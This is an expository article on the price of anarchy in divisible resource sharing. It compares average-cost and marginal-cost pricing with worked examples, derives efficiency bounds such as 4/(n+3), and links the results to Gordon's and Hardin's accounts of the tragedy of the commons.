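# The price of anarchy when strategic users share a divisible resource

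## What is being shared, and what does the price of anarchy measure?

The price of anarchy is a measure from game theory of how much a group loses when its members each act for their own benefit instead of following the plan that would be best for the group. It applies naturally to a resource that several users share. The resource here is divisible, so a user can take any amount of it. Examples include capacity on a communication link and processor time on a shared machine. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) lists packet routing, congestion control, scheduling and blockchain systems among the applications.

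To work out and impose the best division of a resource, a supplier would have to know what each amount is worth to each user. Suppliers typically don't know this, and Johari (2007) starts from that difficulty in *The Price of Anarchy and the Design of Scalable Resource Allocation Mechanisms*. The usual alternative is to charge every user the same price per unit, which depends on total demand, and let each user decide how much to take. When there are few users, each can see that its own demand moves the price, and the amounts they settle on usually differ from the ones a fully informed planner would pick.

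### One link and its users

A communication link is shared by $n$ users. User $i$ sends data at a rate $x_i \ge 0$ and values this rate at $U_i(x_i)$, in money. The function $U_i$ is increasing, differentiable and concave (each extra unit is worth no more than the last), with $U_i(0) \ge 0$. The rates add up to a total $X$, which costs $C(X)$ to carry, where $C(0) = 0$ and $C$ is convex (each extra unit costs at least as much as the last). This cost might be equipment, or the money value of delay and lost packets. We also assume that the cost of one more unit eventually exceeds what any user would pay for it, since otherwise the best total could be infinite.

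Every user pays $p(X)$ per unit. User $i$ therefore ends up with the payoff

$$U_i(x_i) - x_i\,p(X).$$

The two standard choices for $p(X)$ are the average cost $C(X)/X$ and the marginal cost $C'(X)$. Most of the set-up also works for any other price that does not fall as demand grows, provided that the payments together cover the cost and that each user's bill is convex in its own demand. Requiring a single price is a real restriction. Harks and Miller (2011), in *The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games*, defend it as practical in a large network, because each resource then has to send its users only one number.

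This section uses one small example. Two users share the link, and each has the valuation $U(x) = 12x - x^2/2$ for rates up to 12, beyond which more data adds no value. The cost is $C(X) = X^2/2$ and the price is $p(X) = X$, which equals the marginal cost.

### Surplus

Surplus is the sum of all valuations minus the cost of supply:

$$S = \sum_i U_i(x_i) - C(X).$$

Payments do not appear in the surplus, because the supplier receives whatever the users pay. Suppose both users in the example take 3 units. Each values its 3 units at 31.5, pays 18 at a price of 6 per unit, and keeps 13.5. The supplier collects 36, spends 18 on carrying the traffic, and keeps 18. Together the three parties keep 45, which equals the valuations minus the cost, $63 - 18$. A different price with the same rates would move money between the parties without changing this total.

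Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, gives the standard argument for maximising surplus. If another allocation has a larger surplus, the parties could switch to it, and the winners could pay the losers enough to leave nobody worse off and somebody strictly better off. So as long as money can change hands freely, an allocation that cannot be improved in this way must maximise surplus. The argument treats a unit of money as equally important to everyone. Johari concedes that people in different income classes value money differently, and that a community may care more about fairness than about total surplus.

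(Not everyone counts the same way. Harks and Miller point out that Moulin, in work from 2008, takes the surplus at an equilibrium to be the sum of the users' payoffs alone, which leaves out whatever the supplier keeps. On that count the allocation above is worth 27 and not 45. The two measures agree when payments exactly cover the cost, as they do under average-cost pricing.)

### The optimum, and two ways to treat a price

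Give user $i$ a sliver more of the resource. The valuations rise by $U_i'(x_i)$ per unit and the cost rises by $C'(X)$ per unit. At the optimum neither a small increase nor a small cut can help, so

$$U_i'(x_i) = C'(X)$$

for every user with a positive amount. A user with nothing must have $U_i'(0) \le C'(X)$. Since surplus is concave, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. In the example they read $12 - x = 2x$, which gives 4 units each and a surplus of 48.

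Now let the users choose. A price-taking user treats the price as a fixed number, and so it takes more until the next unit is worth exactly the price:

$$U_i'(x_i) = p(X).$$

This condition coincides with the condition for the optimum if $p(X) = C'(X)$, so price-taking users who face the marginal cost choose the efficient allocation without anyone else having to know their valuations. This makes marginal-cost pricing attractive, and Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006) start from a mechanism with this property in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*. Price-taking is a reasonable assumption for one household among millions, but much less so when a handful of service providers buy capacity on the same link. Johari gives that case as a reason to drop the assumption.

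A price-anticipating user takes into account that one more unit raises the price of all the units it already takes. Differentiating the payoff gives two terms on the cost side instead of one:

$$U_i'(x_i) = p(X) + x_i\,p'(X).$$

Again, this condition is for a user with a positive amount; for a user with nothing, the left side is at most $p(X)$. The conditions for the two kinds of user differ only by the term $x_i\,p'(X)$. This term grows with the user's own demand, so the largest users depart furthest from price-taking, and a user who takes almost nothing behaves nearly like a price-taker.

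A Nash equilibrium is a set of amounts from which no single user gains by deviating alone. The optimum in the example is not a Nash equilibrium. With both users at 4, the price is 8 and each has a payoff of 8. If one of them cuts its demand to $2\tfrac{2}{3}$, the price drops to $6\tfrac{2}{3}$ and that user's payoff rises to $10\tfrac{2}{3}$. In the only equilibrium, each user demands 3, since $12 - 3 = 6 + 3$, and the surplus is 45. Both users prefer this to the optimum because their payoffs rise from 8 to 13.5. The supplier's earnings fall from 32 to 18, a loss of 14 that exceeds the users' combined gain of 11 by the 3 units of missing surplus.

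Rosen (1965) proves in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that an equilibrium exists whenever each user's payoff is continuous in everyone's choices and concave in the user's own, and the choices come from a closed, bounded and convex set. The assumptions above satisfy these conditions, since the choices can be bounded without loss because no user would ever ask for more than some large finite amount. Uniqueness requires stronger conditions. For marginal-cost pricing, Johari shows that if the price is differentiable everywhere, then either every Nash equilibrium is optimal or there is exactly one.

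### From one ratio to the price of anarchy

The efficiency ratio is the surplus at a Nash equilibrium divided by the surplus at the optimum. In the example it is $45/48$, or about 0.94. It can't exceed 1, by the definition of the optimum. It can't be negative either. Each user could take nothing and have a payoff of $U_i(0) \ge 0$, so no user's equilibrium payoff is below zero, and the supplier does not lose money because the payments cover the cost. (If the optimum itself has zero surplus, every equilibrium is optimal and the convention is to set the ratio to 1.)

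The price of anarchy is defined for a class of games rather than a single game. To compute it, we fix a pricing rule and a family of valuations and cost functions, find the lowest efficiency ratio across all equilibria of all games in the family, and take the inverse. A price of anarchy of 1 means that no equilibrium of any game in the class loses efficiency.

The same result appears in the literature under several different numbers. The best-known one concerns a resource in fixed supply and the proportional allocation mechanism, or Kelly mechanism, in which each user names a payment and receives a share in proportion to it. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* proved that this mechanism guarantees at least 3/4 of the maximum utility. Johari's thesis gives the result as a 25% efficiency loss, *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources*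 (2015) as a price of anarchy of at most 4/3, and *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014) as a lower bound of 3/4 on the price of anarchy. Harks and Miller use "price of anarchy" for 1 minus the worst ratio, which would make it 1/4. If $r$ is the worst efficiency ratio, the price of anarchy is $1/r$ and the fraction lost is $1 - r$, so a price of anarchy of 4/3 means a loss of a quarter, not a third.

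The measure comes from computer science. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance the internet loses because no authority coordinates it. Computer scientists already had ratios for what an algorithm loses through limited computing power and through having to act before it has all the information. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou added one for lack of coordination, which they called the "coordination ratio". Their model was simpler than the link above in one respect, since each agent had a fixed amount of traffic and chose only which of several parallel links to send it over. They measured performance by the expected load on the busiest link.

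In a simple example, two agents with one unit of load each choose between two identical links. If each agent tosses a coin, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the busiest link is therefore 3/2, against an optimum of 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that this ratio never exceeds 3/2 at any equilibrium on two identical links, however many agents there are. The same game also has equilibria in which the agents use different links and achieve the optimum. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou objected that reaching the best equilibrium already takes some implicit coordination, and they wanted to measure the loss caused by a lack of coordination.

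Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of the 1999 paper, adopted it. Their measure is a ratio of costs, with the equilibrium cost in the numerator. Inverting this ratio does not give a ratio of surpluses, because surplus also includes the value users get from the resource.

A worst-case bound holds for every game in the class, so a supplier can rely on it without knowing any user's valuation. If the bound is tight, some game in the class reaches it or comes arbitrarily close, so no better guarantee is possible for that class. The bound does not predict the loss in an ordinary case. The loss in the example above is about 6%. In a two-server example in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (2026), users put too much load on the faster server,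 and the equilibrium cost is about 0.335% above the optimum. The guarantee also depends on how well the class matches the system at hand, and it can weaken or disappear for a wider class of cost functions.

### Why linear valuations are the worst case

The worst game is hard to find when valuations can be any concave functions, so most bounds for price-anticipating users begin by replacing each valuation with a straight line that has the same slope at the equilibrium. The claim is that this leaves the equilibrium unchanged and can only lower the efficiency ratio. Johari uses this step first for fixed supply and then with a cost function, and Harks and Miller use it for a broad family of cost-sharing rules.

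Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be a Nash equilibrium with total $X$, and let $a_i = U_i'(x_i)$ be the slope of user $i$'s valuation there. User $i$'s new valuation of an amount $y$ is $a_i y$. The equilibrium condition depends on each valuation only through its slope at $x_i$, which has not changed. The payoffs are still concave, so the condition is still sufficient for equilibrium. The same amounts are therefore an equilibrium of the new game, which is the first half of the claim.

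For the second half, draw the tangent to $U_i$ at $x_i$. It meets the vertical axis at height

$$k_i = U_i(x_i) - a_i x_i.$$

Let $K$ be the sum of these heights. Let $L = \sum_i a_i x_i - C(X)$ be the surplus at the equilibrium under the linear valuations, and $L^*$ the largest surplus any allocation achieves under them. The equilibrium surplus under the original valuations is then $K + L$.

Concavity comes in next. A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents, so at the original optimum, with amounts $x_i^*$,

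$$U_i(x_i^*) \le k_i + a_i x_i^*.$$

Sum this over the users and subtract the cost of the total. The original optimal surplus is at most $K$ plus the linear surplus at the amounts $x_i^*$, and so at most $K + L^*$. Hence

$$\text{original ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{K + L}{K + L^*}.$$

It remains to drop $K$, and this is where $U_i(0) \ge 0$ matters. Apply the tangent inequality at zero instead of at the optimum: $0 \le U_i(0) \le k_i$. So $K$ is not negative. Adding the same non-negative number to the top and bottom of a fraction that is at most 1 can only push it towards 1, and therefore

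$$\frac{K + L}{K + L^*} \;\ge\; \frac{L}{L^*}.$$

The right-hand side is the efficiency ratio of the game with linear valuations. (If $L^* = 0$ then $L = 0$ too, and the original equilibrium was already optimal.)

In the example, the slope at the equilibrium is 9 and each tangent meets the axis at $31.5 - 27 = 4.5$, so $K = 9$. With valuations of $9y$, the equilibrium is still 3 each, since $9 = 6 + 3$, and its surplus is $54 - 18 = 36$. The optimal total rises to 9, which gives a surplus of 40.5. The original ratio was $45/48$, about 0.94. Replacing the curves with their tangents lowers it to $45/49.5$, about 0.91, and subtracting 9 from the numerator and denominator lowers it further to $36/40.5$, about 0.89.

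The theorem fails without the condition at zero. Subtracting 22 from each user's valuation at every amount, including zero, changes no slopes, so users behave the same way and the linear game stays the same. But the equilibrium surplus falls from 45 to 1 and the optimal surplus from 48 to 4, so the ratio drops to 1/4, far below the linear game's 0.89. By choosing other constants, you could make the ratio as bad as you liked.

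The replacement doesn't change the number of users, the cost function or the pricing rule, so it works within any class of games defined by those three. It also makes the optimum easy to compute. When every valuation is linear, the best way to allocate a total $X$ is to give all of it to the user with the largest slope, $a_{\max}$, so $L^*$ is the maximum of $a_{\max} X - C(X)$ over $X$. For a given cost function and pricing rule, finding the worst game then requires searching over $n$ slopes instead of $n$ arbitrary curves.

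## Why do users take too much under one price and too little under another?

A price-anticipating user stops increasing its share when one more unit is worth $p(X) + x_i\,p'(X)$ to it, while at the optimum one more unit is worth $C'(X)$. The pricing rule determines which of these is larger, and so whether users take too much or too little.

Write $c(X) = C(X)/X$ for the average cost. Since $C(X) = X\,c(X)$, the marginal cost is

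$$C'(X) = c(X) + X\,c'(X).$$

One more unit itself costs $c(X)$, and it also raises the average cost of all $X$ units. The average cost never falls as $X$ grows, because $C$ is convex and starts at zero.

### Two wedges

Under average-cost pricing $p = c$, so a user faces

$$c(X) + x_i\,c'(X).$$

This is less than the marginal cost by $(X - x_i)\,c'(X)$. The user accounts for the higher average cost on its own $x_i$ units but not on the units others take. The gap is smaller for a user with a larger share of the total. A user who takes everything faces the full marginal cost, and a very small user faces little more than the average cost.

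Average-cost pricing can arise without anyone choosing it. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, give the example of a queue that serves data packets in order of arrival. If $C(X)$ is the total delay and packets arrive in random order, each user bears delay in proportion to the traffic it sends, which is exactly its share at average cost. The same happens in the road traffic models that Harks and Miller describe, where every driver on a road bears the current travel time. Average cost is also the only single price that covers the cost exactly, which is a budgetary reason to choose it.

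Under marginal-cost pricing $p = C'$, and a user faces

$$C'(X) + x_i\,C''(X).$$

Here the first term covers the whole cost of the extra unit, including the part that falls on others. The second term is only a transfer to the supplier, so it costs the group nothing, but it leads the user to take less in order to keep its own price down. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games*, study this as a "Cournot oligopsony", a market in which a few buyers choose quantities and know that they move the price. Economists have used such models for labour markets with few employers, where an employer that has to raise everyone's wage to attract one more worker will hire fewer workers than it would at a fixed wage.

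(If the cost is linear, $c'$ and $C''$ are both zero. The two rules then charge the same price and neither causes a loss.)

The wedges describe one user's decision, but they also determine whether the total can be too high or too low, even when users have different valuations. Assume that $C'$ is strictly increasing, and let $X$ be the equilibrium total and $X^*$ the optimal total. Under average-cost pricing, $X$ can't be below $X^*$. If it were, some user would be taking less than at the optimum and would value one more unit at $C'(X^*)$ or more. But at this equilibrium no user values one more unit at more than $C'(X)$, which would be less than $C'(X^*)$. Under marginal-cost pricing, $X$ can't be above $X^*$. If it were, some user would be taking more than at the optimum and would value its last unit at $C'(X^*)$ or less. But every user with a positive amount values its last unit at $C'(X)$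 or more, which would be above $C'(X^*)$.

The argument for average cost assumes that the amount a user would pay for the resource does not depend on how much money the user has. *Two Versions of the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moulin and Watts, 1995) proves that overuse occurs without this assumption, as long as preferences are convex and both goods are normal, meaning that a richer user wants more of each. It also shows that overuse is worse when users choose how much input to contribute and share the output in proportion to their input than when they choose their output and share the cost.

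### What price-taking users would do

Price-taking users reach the optimum under marginal-cost pricing. Under average-cost pricing, they stop when one more unit is worth only its price, the average cost $c(X)$. They ignore the cost increase on their own units as well as on other users' units, so total use is at least as large as with price-anticipating users.

Users therefore take less under both rules when they anticipate their own effect on the price. Under average-cost pricing, this reduction brings the total closer to the optimum but never below it. Under marginal-cost pricing, the total would otherwise have been optimal, so the reduction makes it too low.

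Price-taking under average cost can use up the entire surplus. A fishery model published by the FAO, the United Nations agency for food and agriculture, has a stock of fish worth $S$, which the active fishermen split equally. A boat costs $p$ to rent, and anyone may enter. Fishermen keep entering as long as an equal share of the catch is worth more than a boat, so entry stops when $S/n = p$. At that point they are spending $np = S$ on boats to catch fish worth $S$. A single boat would have caught the same fish for $p$. (This is the kind of game in which users choose inputs, but the mechanism is the same: each entrant looks at the average return and not at what its entry adds to the catch.)

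### The same users under both prices

Let $n$ users each have the valuation $U_i(x) = x$, and let the cost be $C(X) = X^2$. The surplus is

$$X - X^2 = \tfrac14 - \left(X - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

so the optimal total is $1/2$ and the optimal surplus is $1/4$. How the users divide this total makes no difference, because a unit is worth the same to all of them.

Under average-cost pricing the price is $X$ and the equilibrium condition is $1 = X + x_i$. Every user therefore takes the same amount, $x_i = 1/(n+1)$, which gives

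$$X = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{surplus} = \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

Harks and Miller prove that this is the lowest, and so the worst, ratio for any $n$ identical users whose average cost is convex.

Under marginal-cost pricing the price is $2X$ and the condition is $1 = 2X + 2x_i$. Each user takes half as much as before, and

$$X = \frac{n}{2(n+1)}, \qquad \text{surplus} = \frac{n(n+2)}{4(n+1)^2}, \qquad \text{ratio} = 1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}.$$

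| Users | Total, average cost | Ratio, average cost | Total, marginal cost | Ratio, marginal cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.333 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.331 | 0.455 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.039 | 0.495 | 0.9999 |

A single user under average-cost pricing pays what its use costs to supply, so its payoff equals the surplus and it chooses the optimum. Under marginal-cost pricing, the same user pays $2x^2$ for an amount $x$ that costs $x^2$ to supply, so it takes half the efficient amount. As the number of users grows, each user's share shrinks and its behaviour approaches price-taking. This moves the total toward the optimum under marginal-cost pricing, but under average-cost pricing the total approaches 1 and the surplus approaches zero.

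When $n = 2$, the two rules give the same surplus, because surplus depends only on how far the total is from the optimum of $1/2$, and the totals are $2/3$ under average-cost pricing and $1/3$ under marginal-cost pricing. This tie at two users is specific to this example. For general $n$, average-cost pricing overshoots the optimum by $(n-1)/(2(n+1))$ and marginal-cost pricing undershoots it by $1/(2(n+1))$, so the first error is $n - 1$ times the second. Since the loss is the square of the error, ten users lose 81 times as much under average-cost pricing as under marginal-cost pricing.

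Users would still prefer average-cost pricing. Both rules lead to the same price here, $n/(n+1)$ per unit, but users take twice as much under average-cost pricing, so their payoffs are exactly twice as large. With ten users, their combined payoff is 0.083 under average-cost pricing and 0.041 under marginal-cost pricing. Marginal-cost pricing produces a large surplus, but most of it, 0.207, goes to the supplier. If we counted only the users' payoffs at equilibrium, as Moulin does, average-cost pricing would do better for every $n$ in the table.

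### A wrong total and a wrong division

In this example, users can lose surplus only by taking the wrong total. When valuations differ, they can also divide the total wrongly, so that some units go to users who value them less than others do. Johari observes that engineers often call an allocation efficient if it uses all of the resource, whoever receives it. That definition ignores the surplus lost when the total is divided wrongly.

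To separate the two, let $V(X)$ be the largest sum of valuations that any division of $X$ can achieve. The loss at an equilibrium with total $X$ is then

$$\Big[\big(V(X^*) - C(X^*)\big) - \big(V(X) - C(X)\big)\Big] \;+\; \Big[V(X) - \sum_i U_i(x_i)\Big].$$

The first bracket is what the group would lose by taking $X$ instead of $X^*$ even if it divided $X$ as well as possible. The second bracket is the loss from how the users actually divide $X$. Neither bracket can be negative.

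A division of a given total is efficient when the next unit is worth the same to every user who has some of the resource, and no more than that to anyone who has none. Price-taking users meet this condition under either rule because they all face the same price, and each stops when another unit is worth no more than that price. They can therefore go wrong only in the total they take.

A price-anticipating user's stopping point also depends on the term $x_i\,p'(X)$. If the price rises with the total $X$, this term is greater for larger users, so they stop at a point where one more unit is worth more to them than to smaller users. Moving a little of the resource from a smaller user to a larger one would therefore raise the surplus. Under both average-cost and marginal-cost pricing, larger users get too small a share of the total, whether that total is too high or too low.

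Identical users avoid this error. If two of them took different amounts, equilibrium would require the one taking more to value the next unit more than the other does. But because their valuations are identical and concave, the one taking more values the next unit no more than the other does. They must therefore take equal amounts, and an equal split is the best division of any total.

Both errors occur when the cost is still $C(X) = X^2$ and two users have valuations $x$ and $0.8x$. At the optimum, the first user takes $1/2$, the second takes nothing, and the surplus is 0.25.

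| | Average-cost pricing | Marginal-cost pricing |
|---|---:|---:|
| First user's amount | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second user's amount | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Surplus | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Loss from the wrong total | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Loss from the wrong division | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The total is too high under average-cost pricing, even though the first user takes less than at the optimum, and too low under marginal-cost pricing, even though the second user takes more than at the optimum. "Too much" and "too little" therefore describe the total, not necessarily each user.

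The table also shows that a total close to the optimum does not guarantee a high ratio. With two identical users, average-cost pricing gave a total of 0.667 and a ratio of 0.889. Here the total is closer to the optimum of $1/2$, but the ratio is lower because the second user takes 0.2 units that would each be worth 0.2 more to the first. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden's results imply that 0.80 is the lowest ratio for any two users under average-cost pricing with this cost function.

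They also analyse a rule that corrects the total but not how it is divided. Under "Fair Share", or serial cost sharing, the smaller of two users pays half of what the supply would cost if both took the smaller amount. The larger user pays the rest of the actual cost. The larger user therefore bears the full cost of any extra unit it takes, although there is no single price per unit. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden prove that with linear valuations and a strictly convex cost, the total at equilibrium is optimal for any number of users. In the two-user example the amounts are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the efficient $1/2$. The wrong division still reduces the surplus by 0.04, the same as under average-cost pricing, and the ratio is 0.84.

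### Fixed supply

When supply is fixed and users bid for shares, the proportional allocation mechanism distributes the whole capacity as long as someone pays something, so users cannot take too much or too little in total. Johari and Tsitsiklis recount in *A Game Theoretic View of Efficiency Loss in Resource Allocation* that the mathematician Frank Kelly proved that price-taking users also divide this capacity optimally. Any loss must therefore come from price-anticipating users dividing it wrongly.

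Suppose the capacity is 1 and user $i$ has the valuation $a_i x_i$. User $i$ pays $w_i$, all payments add up to $W$, and the share is $x_i = w_i/W$. Another unit of money buys a price-taking user $1/W$ more of the resource. A price-anticipating user sees that its payment also raises $W$, which makes the resource dearer, so the same money buys only $(1 - x_i)/W$. At equilibrium the extra money must be worth exactly what it costs:

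$$a_i(1 - x_i) = W.$$

The more a user already has, the less another payment adds to its share, so the user who values the resource most stops bidding too early. With two users the condition gives $a_1 x_2 = a_2 x_1$, so their shares are proportional to their slopes. For slopes of 1 and 0.8, the first user gets $5/9$ of the resource when it should get all of it, and the ratio is about 0.91. Johari finds that the worst case for two users with linear valuations is a second slope about 0.41 times the first, where the ratio falls to about 0.83. The ratio is 1 if the slopes are equal, because the division then doesn't matter. It also approaches 1 as the second slope approaches zero, because the second user's share does too.

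A wrong division can do far more damage when the price has a kink. Johari and Tsitsiklis construct a two-user example under marginal-cost pricing in which the price is flat up to a total of 1 and then rises steeply. If the price is $1/2$ up to that point and then rises by 100 for each further unit, and the users' valuations are $x_1$ and $x_2/2$, the optimum gives 1.005 units to the first user and nothing to the second, for a surplus of about 0.501.

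But there is an equilibrium with a total of 1 in which the first user takes 0.005 and the second takes 0.995. The first user gains nothing by taking more, because the price rises steeply once the total passes 1. The second user gains nothing by taking less, because it pays exactly what each unit is worth to it and cutting back would not lower the price. The surplus is 0.0025. The total quantity is only about half a percent below the optimum, but the users and supplier together lose more than 99% of the optimal surplus, almost all of it because most units go to the wrong user.

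## How large is the loss when users pay the average cost?

In the earlier example, average-cost pricing left ten identical users with a third of the available surplus and a hundred with about 4%. These figures are close to the worst possible for a wide class of cost functions. They also apply well beyond communication links, because people who share an unowned fishery or pasture play much the same game.

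### The commons as an average-cost game

The "tragedy of the commons" is the overuse of a resource that many people may use and none can keep the others from using. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation of fisheries arose because the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no earnings beyond the cost of fishing. He thought the same theory applied to petroleum, hunting and trapping.

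*Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to Gordon's 1951 field study on Prince Edward Island. Catches there had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and the fishermen earned little. Gordon explained this by the same free-entry mechanism as in the FAO's fishery model. He reasoned that people decide whether to join by looking at the average catch, so they keep joining until that catch is worth only what it costs to land.

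His 1954 model takes a few lines. Let $E$ be the total fishing effort, $P$ the fish population and $L$ the catch, measured in money. Fishing reduces the population, so $P = a - bL$, and the catch depends on both effort and population, so $L = hEP$. Each unit of effort costs $q$. Eliminating $P$ gives

$$L = \frac{haE}{1 + hbE}.$$

Suppose the first unit of effort brings in four times its cost ($ha = 4q$). Rent is largest when one more unit of effort adds exactly $q$ to the catch, which happens at $hbE = 1$. With free entry, effort grows until the average catch per unit of effort falls to $q$, at $hbE = 3$. Effort is then three times the level that maximizes rent, the catch is only 50% larger, and the rent is zero.

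This becomes an average-cost game if each fisherman chooses how much fish to catch instead of how much effort to put in. All the boats work the same stock, so a fish takes the same effort whoever catches it, and the cost per unit of catch is $q/\big(h(a - bL)\big)$. This average cost rises with total use. It consists of time and fuel for fishermen, and of delay for users of the queue described earlier. *Random Priority* gives the general condition that a technology with increasing marginal cost is the common property of its users.

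*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the argument famous with a herdsman deciding whether to add an animal to a shared pasture. He receives all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly 1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears "only a fraction of −1". In the average-cost game, this fraction is the user's share of total use, $x_i/X$, because each user bears the rise in average cost only on its own units.

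Hardin concluded that every herdsman keeps adding animals "without limit", but this does not follow in this game. As the pasture fills up, another animal brings in less, and at some point even a purely selfish herdsman stops. The surplus left at that point depends on the number of herdsmen. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay "widely influential but conceptually flawed" for tracing the problem to free will in a world with limited carrying capacity, and contrasts it with earlier work on property rights, including Gordon's. The game supports Gordon's emphasis on property rights, since a single owner of the same pasture, with the same limited capacity, would lose none of the surplus.

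### Why a balanced budget leaves only one price

In a fishery, nobody decides to charge the average cost. A supplier who does set a price might still have to charge it. Suppose that every user pays the same price $p$ per unit, and that the payments must equal the cost exactly, whatever the users demand. The payments add up to $pX$, so

$$pX = C(X), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad p = \frac{C(X)}{X}$$

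whenever anyone takes anything. Harks and Miller state this as a proposition. It still holds if the supplier may let the price depend on the individual demands and not only on their total, because the equation fixes the price either way.

A cooperative that must break even and charge all its members the same price has to use average-cost pricing, so the loss results from these two requirements together. Relaxing either one gives a supplier more options. A supplier who may keep a profit can charge the marginal cost, which brings in twice the total cost when $C(X) = X^2$. *An efficient and almost budget balanced cost sharing method* (Moulin, 2010) shows that when a supplier may charge users differently, exact balance and full efficiency are compatible if and only if the cost is a polynomial of degree at most $n - 1$.

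### Three guarantees

Moulin (2008) worked out how large this loss can be for a single resource in *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing*. Harks and Miller extended his two bounds to networks, in which a user may need several resources at once, and added the bound for identical users given earlier. The guarantee depends on what we assume about the cost:

| Users | Any convex cost: $1/n$ | Convex average cost: $4/(n+3)$ | Convex average cost, identical users: $4n/(n+1)^2$ |
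|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.308 | 0.331 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

The entries are the lowest possible efficiency ratios. "Convex average cost" means that $C(X)/X$ rises at a constant or increasing rate. This condition is stronger than convexity of $C$, but every polynomial cost with non-negative coefficients and no fixed charge satisfies it.

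Moulin's measure of surplus excludes the supplier's profit, but the supplier makes no profit under average-cost pricing, so his bounds coincide with Harks and Miller's. In the earlier example with valuations $x$ and $0.8x$, the users' payoffs under average-cost pricing are 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to the whole surplus of 0.20. Under marginal-cost pricing, their payoffs add up to only 0.10 of a surplus of 0.19, so we could infer little about one measure from a bound on the other.

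### Where $4/(n+3)$ comes from

Suppose the cost is $C(X) = X^2$, so the price is $p(X) = X$, and each user has a linear valuation $a_i x_i$. Linear valuations are enough because, as shown earlier, they include the worst case. Let user 1 have the highest slope, $a_1$.

For a user with a positive amount, the equilibrium condition is now

$$a_i = X + x_i.$$

The user therefore keeps $a_i - X = x_i$ on each unit, and has a payoff of $x_i^2$. Since payments exactly cover the cost, the surplus at equilibrium is the sum of these payoffs, $\sum_i x_i^2$. (A user who takes nothing adds nothing to it.)

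The optimum gives everything to user 1. The surplus from an amount $Y$ is then $a_1 Y - Y^2$, which is largest at $Y = a_1/2$, where it equals $a_1^2/4$. Substituting $a_1 = X + x_1$ gives

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{4\sum_i x_i^2}{(X + x_1)^2}.$$

The valuations have dropped out, and we only need to find the amounts that make this fraction smallest. User 1's amount appears twice in the denominator, once in the total and once by itself:

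$$X + x_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the squared weights times the sum of the squared terms. The weights here are 2 for user 1 and 1 for each of the other $n - 1$ users, so their squares add up to $4 + (n - 1) = n + 3$. Therefore

$$(X + x_1)^2 \le (n+3)\sum_i x_i^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{ratio} \ge \frac{4}{n+3}.$$

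The two sides are equal exactly when the amounts are proportional to the weights. In the worst game, the top user takes a share of $2/(n+1)$ and every other user takes $1/(n+1)$. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden reach the same result by setting $a_1 = 1$, which makes the optimal surplus $1/4$, and then using a Lagrange multiplier to find the lowest equilibrium surplus.

For two users, the worst-case shares are $2/3$ and $1/3$. The example with slopes of 1 and 0.8 has these shares, since the amounts were 0.4 and 0.2, so it is the worst two-user game, with a ratio of $4/5$. Changing the second slope in either direction raises the ratio. It is about 0.82 at a slope of 0.7 or 0.9, and 0.889 at a slope of 1, where the users are identical. At 0.5 the second user drops out and the ratio is 1.

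So far this covers only one cost function, but the other convex average costs can't do worse. Write $c$ for the average cost and $c'$ for its slope, both at the equilibrium total $X$. A user with a positive amount now stops at $a_i = c + x_i c'$, so the equilibrium surplus is $c'\sum_i x_i^2$. A convex curve lies on or above its tangents, so an amount $Y$ has an average cost of at least $c + c'(Y - X)$. Giving $Y$ to user 1 therefore produces a surplus of at most

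$$Y\big(a_1 - c - c'(Y - X)\big) = c'\,Y\,(X + x_1 - Y) \le \frac{c'(X + x_1)^2}{4}.$$

Dividing the equilibrium surplus by this limit cancels $c'$ and leaves the same fraction as before. (If $c'$ is zero, the average cost is constant up to $X$ and there is no loss.) A steeper cost can reduce the loss. Ten identical users keep about 45% of the optimal surplus when the average cost is $X^3$, compared with 33% when it is $X$.

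### Why the loss grows with the number of users

The price of anarchy for convex average costs is $(n+3)/4$ with $n$ users, so each additional user increases it by $1/4$. This assumes the cost function stays the same as users join, so it doesn't cover capacity that grows with the number of users.

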